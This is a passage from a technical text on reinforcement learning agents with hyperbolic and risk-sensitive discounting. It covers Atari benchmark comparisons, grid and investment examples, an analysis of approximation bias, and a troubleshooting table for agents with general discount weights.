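w_i γ_i^t/(w_1 γ_1^t + w_2 γ_2^t + … + w_m γ_m^t).

This is the same update as for an agent that learns about an unknown risk by surviving. The network also receives the time as an input, and every estimate assumes that the agent will take the action the combined values recommend at the next step. This makes the agent follow the plan it made at its first step. An agent whose later selves keep their own weights needs an equilibrium solver instead.

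Moghimi and colleagues compared this agent with four others on 50 Atari games, training each on 40 million frames with three random seeds. The multi-horizon agents used ten constants. The percentages are the time-consistent agent's score improvements over each alternative.

| Alternative | Games in which the time-consistent agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic with fixed weights | 39 | 18% |
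| The same, with the time as an input | 33 | 8% |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 40 | 51% |
| Ten constants, acting on the largest | 36 | 17% |

Giving the time to the fixed-weight agent removes more than half of the median advantage, so knowing the time helps by itself. The last two agents in the table lacked this information, so those comparisons are harder to interpret. The agent that learned ten constants but acted on the largest also outperformed the ordinary geometric agent in 30 games, with a median improvement of 10 per cent. This supports the earlier explanation that learning many horizons helps even without hyperbolic preferences.

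The approximation may explain part of the remaining 8 per cent. The values of u are 1 − b^i for i = 0 to 9, and each is weighted by the distance to the next value. The first discount constant is 0, so its estimate contains only the immediate reward. With κ = 0.05 and the published settings, b is about 0.68 and this estimate gets a third of the total weight. The next reward then has 65 per cent of the weight of the present one, whereas the exact hyperbolic discount gives it 95 per cent. Later weights fall slowly, so the result resembles quasi-hyperbolic discounting in which all future rewards are multiplied by an extra factor of 0.67.

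The fixed-weight agents have this bias towards the present at every step. The time-consistent agent has it only at the first step, because 0^t is 0 for every t above 0. The time-consistent agent's advantage may therefore come partly from losing an accidental bias, and none of the reported comparisons separates this effect from that of consistency itself. Repeating the comparison with many more constants, or with a better approximation of the integral, would separate the two.

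The scores are also undiscounted totals of rewards whose size the training procedure had limited. A higher score means that an agent plays better by that standard, but not that it follows hyperbolic preferences more closely. In addition, the discount's horizon stops growing because the largest constant in the approximation is about 0.9985, which limits the half-mass horizon to about 470 steps.

### Adding attitudes to risk

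Moghimi and colleagues mainly aim to combine general discounting with risk aversion. How a risk-averse agent values a future reward depends partly on the rewards it has already collected, so it needs to track them. The algorithm stores their total, divided by the current discount weight, as part of the state. It also learns the whole distribution of future returns instead of only the expectation.

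In a small grid example, an agent commits to one of six targets. Target 1 takes two moves to reach, and each later target takes two more than the one before it. Target 4 always gives a reward of 20. Each of the others gives one of two rewards with equal probability: 40 or 0 for target 1, 70 or 0 for target 2, 40 or 10 for target 3, 70 or 20 for target 5, and 40 or 30 for target 6.

| Attitude to risk | Geometric, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, κ = 1 |
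|---|---|---|
| Neutral | target 2 | target 1 |
| Moderately averse | target 3 | target 5 |
| Strongly averse | target 4 | target 6 |

Compared with geometric discounting, hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and the risk-averse agents choose more distant ones, because hyperbolic weights fall faster at first and more slowly later. The approximation matched all three hyperbolic choices with ten geometric constants, two of the choices with six constants, and one with three constants.

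In a second experiment, an investor starts with 100 and can pay 100 for one goal halfway through or 150 for another at the end that is worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, the risk-neutral investor took the early goal in 28 per cent of runs with γ = 0.99 and in 44 per cent with hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.05. Moghimi and colleagues see this as a preference reversal that geometric discounting cannot capture. But a geometric investor with γ of about 0.976 would have the same best policy as the hyperbolic one, because only two reward dates matter here and both investors would weight the second 0.7 times as much as the first. The experiment therefore shows the effect of stronger discounting, and showing the effect of the hyperbolic shape would require at least three reward dates.

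Risk aversion also matters less as the agent ages. As the remaining discount mass shrinks, future rewards can change the agent's total, discounted from the start, by less. If the agent's utility is a smooth function of that total, the function becomes almost linear over the totals still possible, and the agent acts as if it were risk-neutral. For one standard measure of risk aversion with strength b, Moghimi and colleagues show that an agent that ignores risk from step T on loses at most b R² D²/8, where R is the range of the rewards and D is the discount mass from T on. With b = 1, R = 1 and D = 0.1, this is about 0.001. The bound assumes that the discount weights are geometric from step T on.

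### Finding the cause of unexpected behaviour

Different errors can produce similar behaviour, and a correct agent with general weights can look faulty to someone used to geometric discounting. The following checks help tell the causes apart.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always plans to start a task soon and never does | Weights that depend on delay, a clock that keeps restarting, or a moving search window | Record the weights of two fixed dates at several ages. If their ratio stays the same, increase the search depth |
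| The agent takes different actions in the same state at different ages | Normal for general weights, or an inconsistent discount | See whether the earlier plan already included the change |
| The agent drops a plan after an observation | New information, or an inconsistent discount | Repeat the run with the agent's beliefs held fixed |
| An old agent ignores distant rewards | A fixed search depth, or a cap on the discount ratio | Compute Γ_(t+N)/Γ_t, then double the depth N |
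| The agent becomes short-sighted after a restart | The clock went back to 1 | Compare the stored age before and after the restart |
| Behaviour changes at an age when it should not | Search settings that do not suit the shrinking weights | Divide returns by the current weight and compare with an exact solution of a small problem |
| All values shrink towards zero with age | No division by Γ_t | Set every reward to 1 and see whether the value stays at 1 |
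| The horizon has the wrong length, or values grow without limit | The program uses λ_t in place of γ_(t+1)/γ_t, or the reverse | Set the rewards to 0 for h steps and 1 afterwards. The value should be Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t |
| The agent settles on a poor action for good | Too little exploration, or a discount under which that action is best | Give the agent the true environment. If it still chooses the action, check the discount and the search |
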